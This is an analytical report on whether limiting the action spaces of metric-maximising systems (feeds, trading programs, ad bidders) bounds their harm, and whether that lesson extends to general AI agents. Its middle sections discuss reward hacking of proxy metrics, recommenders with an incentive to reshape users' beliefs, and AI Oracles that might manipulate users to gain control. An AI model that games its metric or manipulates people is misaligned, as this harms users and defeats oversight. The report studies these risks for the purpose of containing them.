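# Narrow action spaces as the limit on harm from algorithmic metric maximizers

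## The argument and the three kinds of system it rests on

Recommender systems choose which posts and videos people see, trading programs buy and sell securities, and advertising bidders compete for ad space. All three are computer programs that pursue a numerical target, and they have run for years with no person approving each decision. Critics blame them for many harms, but no catastrophe has followed. One explanation is that these programs could take only a few kinds of action. A recommender could only rank items, a trading program could only place orders, and a bidder could only set bids. The explanation matters because companies now build AI agents that write, run code, send messages and spend money, and people disagree about whether the older systems are any guide to the newer ones.

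A *metric maximizer* is a system that chooses whatever it predicts will raise a number it was given, such as clicks, profit or conversions (ad clicks that lead to purchases or sign-ups). A program that scores every available option and outputs the highest-scoring one qualifies, even if it has no desires.

The number is usually a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want but can diverge from it. Vendrov and Nixon, in an essay on recommender systems, describe clicks, time spent and daily active users as easy to measure but only weakly correlated with what users care about. When the metric is time spent, an hour on a feed that someone regrets counts as much as an hour they enjoyed.

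An *action space* is the set of outputs that a system can produce and its operators permit. If bidding software can compute an offer of a million dollars but a check blocks any offer above ten dollars, its action space includes only offers up to ten dollars. The *reach* of a system is the set of outcomes it can bring about in the world through its actions, including through other people's responses. For example, a ranking system outputs only lists, but those lists can influence what people buy, how they vote and whether they quarrel. A system with a small action space can therefore have a large reach, which is why this report later treats narrowness more formally.

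### A recommender ranks posts

X (2026) has published the code behind the "For You" feed on its social network, so anyone can follow a single decision from start to finish. When a user opens the feed, the program collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different responses by this user, among them liking it, replying to it, lingering on it, blocking its author and reporting it. The program combines the estimates into one number:

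score = sum of (weight of each response × predicted probability of that response)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. As an invented example, the weights might be 1 for a like, 5 for a reply and −50 for a report. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report then scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A more quarrelsome post with a 4% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a report scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24, so it ranks higher. The proxy can fail to serve its purpose here because an angry reply adds as much to the score as a friendly one.

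After scoring, the program lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, sorts the list and keeps the top posts. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. The metric is a weighted sum of predicted engagement, and the permitted output is an ordering of posts that other people wrote. The program cannot write a post or send anyone a message.

There are too many rankings for people to approve each one. In 2023 Twitter (now X) reported that its pipeline ran roughly 5 billion times a day, and that each run ranked about 1,500 candidate posts and took under 1.5 seconds on average. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each ranking could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so the company would have needed about 1.7 million reviewers.

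### A trading program places an order

A trading program has to turn a forecast into an order. *Some applications of first-passage ideas to finance* (2013) describes this problem in its simplest form. The trader has a signal that predicts the next price change, pays a fixed cost per share traded, and has a limit on position size. The position may be positive (long, which gains when the price rises) or negative (short, which gains when it falls). The metric is expected gain over a long period.

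*Optimal multi-asset trading with linear costs* (2019) explains that the obvious rule, to trade whenever the predicted price change exceeds the cost of trading, falls short because it ignores the persistence of the signal. Suppose the program predicts a rise of 1 cent over the next minute, each minute's predicted rise is nine-tenths of the one before, and trading costs 3 cents a share. The rule produces no trade, because 1 cent is less than 3. But the predicted rises add up to 10 cents (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), so buying is worthwhile despite the expected loss over the first minute.

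*Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) contains the best rule for a trading program with a strict cap on position size. The program should switch between the largest long position and the largest short position it is allowed whenever its forecast passes a threshold, which depends on the trading cost. If the cap is 1,000 shares and the program is 1,000 short, a strong enough forecast of a price rise leads it to place one order for 2,000 shares, which makes it 1,000 long.

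The model leaves out price impact, the tendency of purchases to push the price up and sales to push it down. Price impact hardly matters for a small trader, but it is how a large trader's orders affect everyone else in the market.

The legal definition of *algorithmic trading* in the handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, in effect describes the program's action space. The program may decide whether to start an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it once submitted, all with "limited or no human intervention".

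The fastest trading happened too quickly for a person to intervene. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used message records from a stock exchange to study races in which several firms try to act first on the same opportunity. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They occurred about once a minute in each stock of the FTSE 100, the index of large London-listed companies, and Aquilina and colleagues attribute about 20% of trading volume to them.

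Not all algorithmic trading runs at that speed. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, notes that at some firms a trader may have to authorise orders before they go out. Firms must also set price collars and maximum order sizes, and limit how many messages a program sends. ESMA expects these controls to work as hard blocks that traders cannot override on their own. So part of the narrowness of a trading program's action space comes from the law rather than the nature of trading, which will make it harder to tell what prevented any harm.

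### A bidding program sets a bid

Many online advertisements are sold by auction while the page loads. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* describes a service that bids on an advertiser's behalf to meet a target return on ad spend (ROAS). An online shoe shop that wants $5 of sales for each $1 of advertising sets a target of 500%, and the service then tries to maximize the value of sales while keeping the average return at that target.

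For each search, the program predicts how likely a click is to lead to a sale and how much the sale would be worth. Suppose it predicts that 4% of clicks from searches for "leather boots" will end in a purchase, averaging $100. Each click is then worth $4 in expected sales, and at a target of 500% the shop can pay 80 cents for it. If the predicted rate for "boot repairs" is 0.5%, the shop can pay only 10 cents. Google's program aims to meet the target across all auctions together, so individual bids can differ from this arithmetic. It bases its predictions on the signals listed in Google's *About Smart Bidding*, including device, location, time of day, browser, the words of the search and the person's earlier visits to the shop's site.

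A bidding system outputs a number, and on exchanges where outside firms run their own bidders, it also chooses an advertisement. According to Google's *Real-time Bidding* guide, the exchange sends a request announcing a free slot, bidders respond with a bid and an ad, and the highest bid wins the auction. Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering* gives the typical response deadline as 80 to 1,000 milliseconds. Adobe reports that it handles more than 400 billion auctions a day and sends 95% of responses in under 60 milliseconds.

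The advertiser's budget also limits the bidder. Spending on a single day can reach twice the average daily budget, but over a month Google charges no more than the sum of the daily budgets. Some advertisers can also cap individual bids. Google recommends against caps because they restrict the optimization, which is a commercial reason for leaving an action space wider than it has to be.

### What separates these systems from general agents

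A *general agent* is an AI system that can take many kinds of action, such as writing, running code, sending messages and spending money. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and names four features that increase it. The three narrow systems have some of these features strongly and others hardly at all.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if its purpose were to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Rankers, traders and bidders are as goal-directed as any general agent.

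Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do so. A bidding algorithm has little of it, because its designers leave open which number to bid and almost nothing else. Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic.

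Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. The narrow systems differ on this feature. A trading program's order can immediately change who owns an asset, but a ranking has no effect until somebody reads it and reacts, and a winning bid produces a sale only if a shopper decides to buy. A general agent with access to a bank account or a server can have an effect without anyone responding.

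Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time. X's ranker scores a user's likely responses to single posts, so its horizon is about as short as a recommender's can be. But Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify had already deployed recommenders based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward over many steps. Such a recommender has an incentive to change users' preferences or beliefs if the change raises the metric later.

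The list does not include breadth of action, but Chan and colleagues come very close to the idea of a narrow action space when they discuss factory robots. They class many of these robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because the robots work strictly inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. A general agent therefore differs from a bidder in several respects at once, and comparing their records cannot show which of those differences was responsible.

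### The premises

The argument from narrow action spaces has no single canonical statement. People make it in passing, or make a neighbouring argument, as Katja Grace does about corporations. Written out, it has three premises:

1. Recommenders, trading programs and bidders maximized their metrics without case-by-case moderation.
2. The damage stayed bounded.
3. The narrow action space kept it bounded.

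*Moderation* here means any human intervention in what a running system does, from approving single decisions to removing content or changing the metric. Premise 1 rules out only the approval of single decisions. The premise is nearly true of feeds and ad auctions, and true of much but not all trading.

Premise 2 does not require the damage to be small. Chan and colleagues warn that low-stakes decisions can add up to destructive harm that is hard to reverse, and they cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Setting a rent is as narrow an action as setting a bid. However, Vendrov and Nixon, who first blamed recommenders for damaged relationships and political radicalization, added a note in 2021 conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was quite weak and speculative.

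Premise 3 is a causal claim and carries most of the weight. The other two could be true and this one false.

### Two conclusions from the same premises

On the *irrelevance reading*, the narrow cases are poor evidence about general agents. If the damage stayed bounded because the action space was narrow, and a general agent's action space isn't narrow, then years of uneventful ad auctions are no reason to expect bounded damage from a system that can run code and move money.

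On the *containment reading*, the narrow cases show that people can contain harm from metric maximizers by restricting what the maximizers can do. The feed and the auction didn't need perfect metrics because their worst available actions were not very bad, and engineers could limit other systems' actions in the same way.

A person can accept much of both readings. The irrelevance reading is about agents with open-ended actions, and the containment reading is about agents that somebody has restricted. The record may offer no reassurance about open-ended agents and still show how to limit harm from restricted ones. The dispute is over whether restriction works on a general agent, which is useful largely because it can do many things. Vendrov and Nixon faced a similar tension. They recommended recommender systems as a proving ground for aligning general AI, but warned that success there could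 create false confidence if the methods stopped working above some level of capability.

Both readings, as stated, lean on premise 3, and it has at least five rivals:

- Weak capability: the systems predicted people and markets too poorly to do great damage whatever their outputs.
- Short planning horizon: they optimized the next click, trade or sale, and so had no use for strategies that pay off slowly.
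- Moderation: people removed content, changed metrics and switched systems off before the damage grew.
- Outside limits: bounds set by the surroundings, such as trading halts, capital requirements and spending caps, stopped losses from spreading.
- People's adaptation: users, traders and advertisers learned how the systems behaved and adjusted to them.

Several of these explanations could be true together, and they weaken the containment reading more than the irrelevance reading. If harm was limited because the systems had weak capabilities or short planning horizons, the record is still no reason to expect limited harm from an agent that is more capable and plans further ahead. The conclusion of the irrelevance reading therefore stands, but for a different reason. The containment reading loses its support, because the record is not evidence that restricting actions works if the restrictions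 were not what limited the harm.

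## What makes an action space narrow, and when narrowness limits harm

It is hard to test the claim that a narrow action space kept the damage bounded until "narrow" has a definite meaning. The word can mean at least four things:

- Few actions: the list of possible outputs is short.
- Few kinds of action: the system can place orders, say, but can't send messages, however many different orders it could place.
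- Small size per action: each output changes little, as when a trading program has a maximum order size.
- Small reach: the system can bring about only a few outcomes in the world, even counting other people's responses.

A system can be narrow in one of these senses and wide in another. A bidding program has one kind of action and each bid is small, but it can make billions of bids.

### Why the number of actions is the wrong measure

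Suppose a recommender picks an ordered list of 10 posts from 1,000 candidates. It has 1,000 choices for the top position, 999 for the next and so on down to 991. That makes about 10^30 possible lists, or about 100 bits, where one bit is a choice between two options. An officer who decides whether to launch a nuclear missile has two options, or one bit, so by this count the officer's action space is far narrower than the recommender's.

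Counting actions is misleading because it gives every difference between them the same weight. Most of the 10^30 lists are nearly interchangeable, since swapping the ninth and tenth posts rarely matters. An engineer could delete almost all of them and leave the feed about as harmful as before, but deleting the single action "launch" would remove nearly all the danger from the missile system.

Counting kinds of action has a different weakness, because the count depends on how the actions are classified. "Sending text" is one kind of action when classified by format but several when classified by effect, since a text can be a recipe, a threat or an instruction to a bank.

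### Worst-case harm and the harm a maximizer causes

A better measure starts from the damage. Call a rule for choosing actions in every situation a *policy*, and let h(π) be the expected harm if the system follows policy π. The *worst-case harm* of an action space A is then

H(A) = the maximum of h(π) over all policies π that use only actions in A

Adding actions to A can raise H(A) or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. A policy can ignore the new actions, so the maximum now covers all the old policies and some new ones. This holds even when the new action is a safety feature. A trading program that gains the ability to cancel its own orders can still follow the most harmful of its old policies and never cancel anything.

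The result assumes that everything outside the system stays the same. An exchange might watch a program more closely after learning about its new powers, and worst-case harm could then fall because of the closer monitoring.

A metric maximizer follows the policy it predicts will score highest, which need not be the most harmful one, so adding actions can increase or decrease the harm it does. In an invented example, a video app's program chooses one action each time someone opens the app, and its metric is minutes watched. Each row of the table adds one action to those in the rows above, and harm is in arbitrary units.

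| Action added | Minutes watched | Harm of this action | Action the program now picks | Harm it causes | Worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a bland clip | 4 | 1 | Bland clip | 1 | 1 |
| Show an infuriating clip | 5 | 3 | Infuriating clip | 3 | 3 |
| Show a lesson the viewer searched for | 6 | 0 | Lesson | 0 | 3 |
| Delete the viewer's saved videos | 0 | 20 | Lesson | 0 | 20 |
| Send a false alert that a friend is in trouble | 9 | 8 | False alert | 8 | 20 |

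Adding the lesson cuts the harm from 3 to 0, because the program can now show something that is both harmless and high-scoring. Adding the option to delete videos makes the worst case far worse but doesn't change what the program does, since deleting videos earns no viewing time. Adding the false alert raises the harm to 8, because it scores higher than the lesson.

Worst-case harm is an upper limit on the harm a maximizer does, and that limit is sometimes very high. A system with many actions and a good metric can be less harmful than one with few actions and a bad metric, so a general agent doesn't necessarily do more damage than a recommender just because it has more options.

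Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if, for some pair of available policies, switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true value. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. The proxy counts only the attic, so cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

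Now suppose the robot's battery lasts for only one room. The conflict disappears, because nothing the robot can do is worth more to the owner than cleaning the attic. The proxy is as crude as before, but it is now safe because the robot has fewer policies to choose from.

Their general results give less reason to think that a short list of actions is enough to prevent hacking. If a system can choose among its actions with any probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true value does and those that rank all policies equally. This holds even with only two actions, because they can be mixed in infinitely many ways.

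Skalse and colleagues prove that some other unhackable proxy always exists when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects the theorem by adding a condition that excludes a degenerate case. The theorem establishes only that some safe proxy exists, so it is little help to a company that has already chosen to maximize clicks. The 2026 paper also shows that the guarantee does not extend to errors in a system's model of its surroundings. Even with a finite list of policies, it may be that every model error that matters makes the ranking of policies unsafe.

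Hackability also doesn't measure how much harm a proxy can do. A proxy is hackable whether its worst conflict with the true value loses the owner a cent or kills someone. We therefore still need to know the worst-case harm to decide whether a limit on actions is good enough.

### Measuring reach

Researchers in artificial life have a measure that comes close to reach. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted to quantify how much control an animal or robot has over its situation. They considered counting its available actions and rejected the idea, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. Their alternative, *empowerment*, is

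empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later sensor readings) over all ways of choosing the actions

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that the later sensor readings carry about which actions the agent took. The maximum is the channel capacity, as if the agent were sending messages through the world to its own future sensors.

Empowerment is simple to calculate when every sequence of actions has one definite result. It is then the logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach, as *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains. An agent with five actions, two of which have the same result, can reach four states, so its empowerment is 2 bits.

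Whether two results count as different depends on the agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. Someone who looks only at which page is open sees the same result either way, but someone who also feels their hands move can tell the difference. They deliberately leave out effects that the agent cannot perceive. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) likewise describe empowerment as measuring both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control.

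Empowerment measured through an agent's own sensors is a poor guide to harm. By that measure, a recommender that records only clicks and viewing time has no empowerment over the family quarrels it causes, because its sensors don't detect them. Replacing the sensor readings with the state of the world fixes this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version of this kind, which measures how much actions can influence the whole sequence of later states.

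The repaired measure still doesn't track harm, because it counts distinguishable outcomes whether or not they matter. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a robot that can either give a person a board of seven switches that affect nothing anyone wants, or let the person reach any of four goals.

The switchboard allows eight choices at each of three steps (flip one of the seven switches, or none), which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the useful kind of help, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or never reach any, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is more than twice as high with the useless switches.

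The same fault is more serious when the outcomes are dangerous. The missile officer's decision carries at most 1 bit, far less than many harmless choices of what to watch. The figure is even lower when the outcome depends partly on chance. If one action has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the only alternative has none, the channel from action to outcome has a capacity of about 0.005 bits.

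Only a value of zero is reassuring, because any value above zero is compatible with disaster. At zero, the state of the world carries no information about what the system did, so every policy leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, and the choice of policy makes no difference to the harm.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues contrast empowerment with a measure that takes, for each goal on a list, the probability that a person would reach it if they tried. If we replace the goals with harmful outcomes and the person with the system, the measure becomes very close to worst-case harm.

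A rougher notion of reach, *interaction bandwidth*, appears in informal online discussions of social media. It is how strongly a company's actions can change a person per hour of contact. On this account, the total change is roughly the average bandwidth multiplied by the hours of contact.

This idea helps explain why a simple program can have a large reach. Suppose a post were so persuasive that every reader gave all their money to one company. A crude ranking program that tried posts at random and repeated the profitable ones would soon show it to everyone. The bandwidth of a feed therefore depends on the content available to rank, and users and creators extend a recommender's reach by supplying that content. The multiplication is only an approximation, because a system that remembers a person can build each interaction on the one before, and its effect may then grow faster than the number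 of hours.

### A decision with two options

A choice from a short menu can have large effects, as a false alarm in Hawaii showed. On 13 January 2018, a warning officer at the state's emergency agency sent an alert telling everyone in Hawaii that a ballistic missile was on its way. According to the FCC, the US communications regulator, the officer picked the template for a live alert from a drop-down menu and then confirmed the choice when prompted.

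The agency was running an exercise at the time. The officer said they heard "this is not a drill" in the exercise message but missed the word "exercise", and so believed the threat was real.

The agency took 38 minutes to issue a correction through the alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. Nicole McGinnis, an FCC official, told the Senate that the alert caused "widespread panic" and that the delay made it worse (*Hawaii False Missile Alert*, 2018).

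The software could only send messages from a list of templates, and its effects came entirely from residents believing those messages. The confirmation prompt couldn't catch this error because it only checked whether the officer meant to send the alert, which the officer did.

### A control law with one action

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). Its only action was to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS followed a fixed rule that turned sensor readings into movements, rather than maximizing a metric. It is still a fair test of the definitions, because worst-case harm does not depend on how a system chooses its actions.

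Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the stabilizer 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly close to a stall at low speeds, the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds. These figures come from the House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) on its investigation of the aircraft after two crashes.

The maximum applied to each command, not to the total. According to a review by the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, every command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever the stabilizer's position. If a faulty sensor kept indicating that the nose was too high, MCAS issued a new command five seconds after the pilot released the switch that moves the stabilizer by hand.

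If each command moved the stabilizer 2.5 degrees and the pilot reversed half a degree each time, after two rounds the stabilizer would be 4 degrees from where it started, although no single command had exceeded the maximum.

The committee concluded that repeated movements of this kind put Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 into dives from which the crews could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people (Axios, 2020, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*). The committee also blamed poor assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and weak oversight by the FAA, so the design of MCAS was one cause among several.

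It is difficult to say how much the larger movement contributed to the harm and how much the repetition did. Five commands of 0.6 degrees would have moved the stabilizer further than one command of 2.5 degrees, so the original limit would not have prevented a dangerous total movement, though it would probably have given the pilots more time.

Boeing had already built a more restricted MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. According to the House Transportation Committee, the tanker's version could move the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. It used at least two sensors, while the airliner's version relied on one, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

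After the crashes, Boeing changed the airliner's software along similar lines. The FAA reports that MCAS now uses both of the aircraft's sensors and acts only once each time they show the nose too high. It also stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the elevator, another surface on the tail. The earlier limit, set in degrees per command, did not depend on whether the pilots could still counteract the result.

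### A system that only writes text

A system confined to text has no direct physical effect. It does harm only through readers who act on its words, but that harm can be large and fast. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report, about 70 characters long, of explosions at the White House and an injured president. The main US share indexes lost about 1% within minutes. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the large American companies in the S&P 500.

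DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reports that the account had nearly two million followers, and it belonged to a news agency that traders had reason to believe. An unknown account could have published the same words with no effect, so a post's effect depends on who publishes it as well as what it says. The losses also reversed almost as quickly as they came, because the agency and the White House could deny the story within minutes. The damage would have been harder to undo if people had responded with something irreversible.

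In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider Oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. They argue that most Oracles would have an incentive to manipulate their users through their answers to gain more control over the world, and that very intelligent ones might be good at it. They propose two designs to prevent this, each addressing a different part of the problem.

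A low-bandwidth Oracle can transmit only a limited amount of information. Its action space is narrow because it has few possible actions, and this rules out some dangers, since a long manipulative argument or a working computer virus will not fit into a few bits. But an Oracle that can answer only yes or no is still dangerous if someone asks it whether to launch missiles and intends to obey. Restricting the Oracle's answers limits the harm only if every permitted answer is safe to act on.

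The other is the counterfactual Oracle, which chooses its answer as if it expected nobody to read it. This design changes the Oracle's incentives but removes no answers from the action space, so the worst-case harm is unchanged. It is similar to changing the video app's metric so that the false alert no longer scores 9. The design protects people only as well as its designers manage to build the new incentive, while a true limit on outputs would hold whatever the Oracle's goal was.

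### The condition for a bound

An action space bounds harm if no sequence of permitted actions, in any situation the system may meet, can cause more harm than people will accept. This harm includes the effects of how people and other machines respond. In symbols, H(A) ≤ L, where L is the acceptable level of harm and the policies in H(A) cover the system's whole period of operation. The situations must include faulty inputs, such as the readings from the broken sensor on the 737 MAX.

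A cap on each action does not meet the condition by itself. If the harms of separate actions add up, and each is at most c, then N actions cause at most N × c. A bidding program with a cap of $10 a bid could spend $10 million on a million advertisements, but a total budget of $1,000 would stop it after a hundred bids at the full price. If the harms compound, the total can be far more than N × c. One movement of the stabilizer might be harmless when tested alone but fatal after several others have left the pilots no room to respond.

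The condition is demanding, but where it holds, the bound on harm does not depend on the quality of the metric or the intelligence of the system. A much more capable program can find better policies within A, but none that does more harm than H(A). Text-only systems probably fail the condition in most settings, since some possible message to some reader would be disastrous. A weak system may do no harm with text simply because it cannot work out what that message is.

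A metric maximizer can also have a good record without meeting the condition. Its harmful actions may score badly, as deleting the saved videos did, or it may be too weak to find the damaging combinations. Even over years of ordinary operation, a program that never deletes anything because deletion wouldn't raise its score looks the same as one that can't delete. Only the second program's record supports the containment reading, since the first may start deleting as soon as its metric, surroundings or capability changes. Malfunctions and attacks are more informative, because they sometimes lead a system to take permitted actions that maximizing its metric would never have led to.

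## Recommenders: how much harm came from ranking items

The second premise of the argument, that the damage stayed bounded, is harder to check for recommenders than for trading programs or bidders. A trading loss appears in somebody's accounts within days. Any harm from a feed lies in what people believe and how they feel, which have many other causes. Researchers have therefore run experiments that change the feeds of randomly chosen people and leave everyone else's alone.

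### Taking the ranking away

The natural comparison for a ranked feed is a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without maximizing any metric. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave chronological feeds to a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in 2023. People with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, although those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. The researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes.

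*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, the supposed tendency of such programs to show people mainly what they already agree with.

Guess and colleagues measured the effect of removing a ranked feed from people who were already used to one. They didn't measure the effect of introducing one, so their results don't establish that ranking has almost no political effect.

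### Switching the ranking on

Gauthier and colleagues could measure both without X's cooperation, because in 2023 X let its users choose between a chronological feed and the ranked "For you" feed. YouGov, a survey company, recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and a random draw assigned each person to one of the two feeds. The researchers paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the draw moved some people onto the ranked feed, moved others off it and left the rest where they were.

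The table gives the main effects in percentage points, each measured against people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
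| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

In the first column, every effect except the last is statistically significant. In the second column, none is.

These shifts are modest, and the estimates are imprecise. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6% called the investigations unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who moved to the ranked feed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.8 to 10.2 points. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the ranking on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

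Party loyalty didn't change in either direction, and neither did affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other. The shifts in opinion seem to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

The experiment measured influence rather than harm, since some people would see a shift towards conservative positions as a loss and others as a gain. But within seven weeks, a program that could only choose and order posts changed what some adults thought about a war and criminal investigations. If the effect held for a million similar users, about 55,000 more of them would regard the investigations as unacceptable.

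It is less clear that maximizing a metric produced the conservative lean. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological feed, as one would expect from a program that maximizes engagement. The ranking also made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear, and liberal posts about 3%. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, here Elon Musk. However, they also cite a study which found that Twitter's first ranked feed, from 2016, already favoured right-wing content years before Musk bought the company. The lean may be a by-product of maximizing engagement, but if somebody introduced it on purpose, it is poor evidence about metric maximizers.

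### Why switching it off changed so little

Sample size doesn't explain the difference between the two columns. The experiment had 3,759 participants who started on the ranked feed and only 1,206 who started on the chronological one, so it was better able to detect an effect of switching ranking off, but it found none.

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the ranked feed changes whom people follow. It shows them posts from accounts they don't follow, including political activists. Activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed, compared with 21.5% in the chronological one, while the share from news organizations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Some users began to follow the activists they came across. A chronological feed shows posts from everyone a user follows, so these users keep seeing the activists' posts after the ranking is turned off.

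To test this, the researchers looked at what people who had switched to the ranked feed would have seen in a chronological feed at the end of the study. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common there than in the feeds of people randomly assigned to stay on the chronological setting. The researchers found no significant change of this kind among people who had switched the ranking off.

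Switching the ranking on changes which posts users see and, over time, which accounts they follow. When it is switched off, the posts change but users still follow the same accounts. People may also keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that led them to it. For either reason, Guess and colleagues could have found no change in 2020 even if Meta's ranking had influenced their participants for years.

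The explanation is still incomplete, because people's original feeds were not randomly assigned. X's default was the ranked feed, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample so that the two groups matched on such traits, and the difference between the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off remained. But unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might affect both the choice of feed and the response to a new one. It is also not yet known whether switching the ranking on has the same effect on other platforms.

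Some support comes from experiments in which people left a platform and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving it during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

X's ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways, but Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2025, varied only the position of certain political posts in the ranked feed. A language model picked out posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and a browser extension on volunteers' computers moved those posts up for some people and down for others. About 1,250 people took part for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Their feelings towards the opposing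 party became about 2 points colder on a 100-point scale when the posts moved up, and about 2 points warmer when they moved down.

This result is compatible with the finding that X's own ranking left affective polarization unchanged, because Gauthier and colleagues measured the effect of the rankings that X's program chose in 2023, while Piccardi and colleagues measured the effect of rankings designed to change hostility. An action space that contains only orderings of posts evidently includes some that make people dislike each other more, whether or not the metric leads the program to pick them.

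Ranking can therefore cause a shift of at least 2 points, but the maximum is unknown because nobody has searched for the most damaging feed possible. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve such a search.

### The verdicts of March 2026

The feed experiments are mostly about politics, but several large legal cases against the platforms concern children.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman named Kaley. By her account, a compulsive social media habit that began in childhood had made her mental health problems worse. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice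 of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube filed its own on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Both appeals are pending.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety. It counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that in August the judge in the same case ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention. That brings the total to $942 million. Meta has said it will appeal, and it can ask to delay payment until a court has heard the appeal, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general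 hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle similar claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the deal ended a federal trial that had begun the week before. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether those claims were true.

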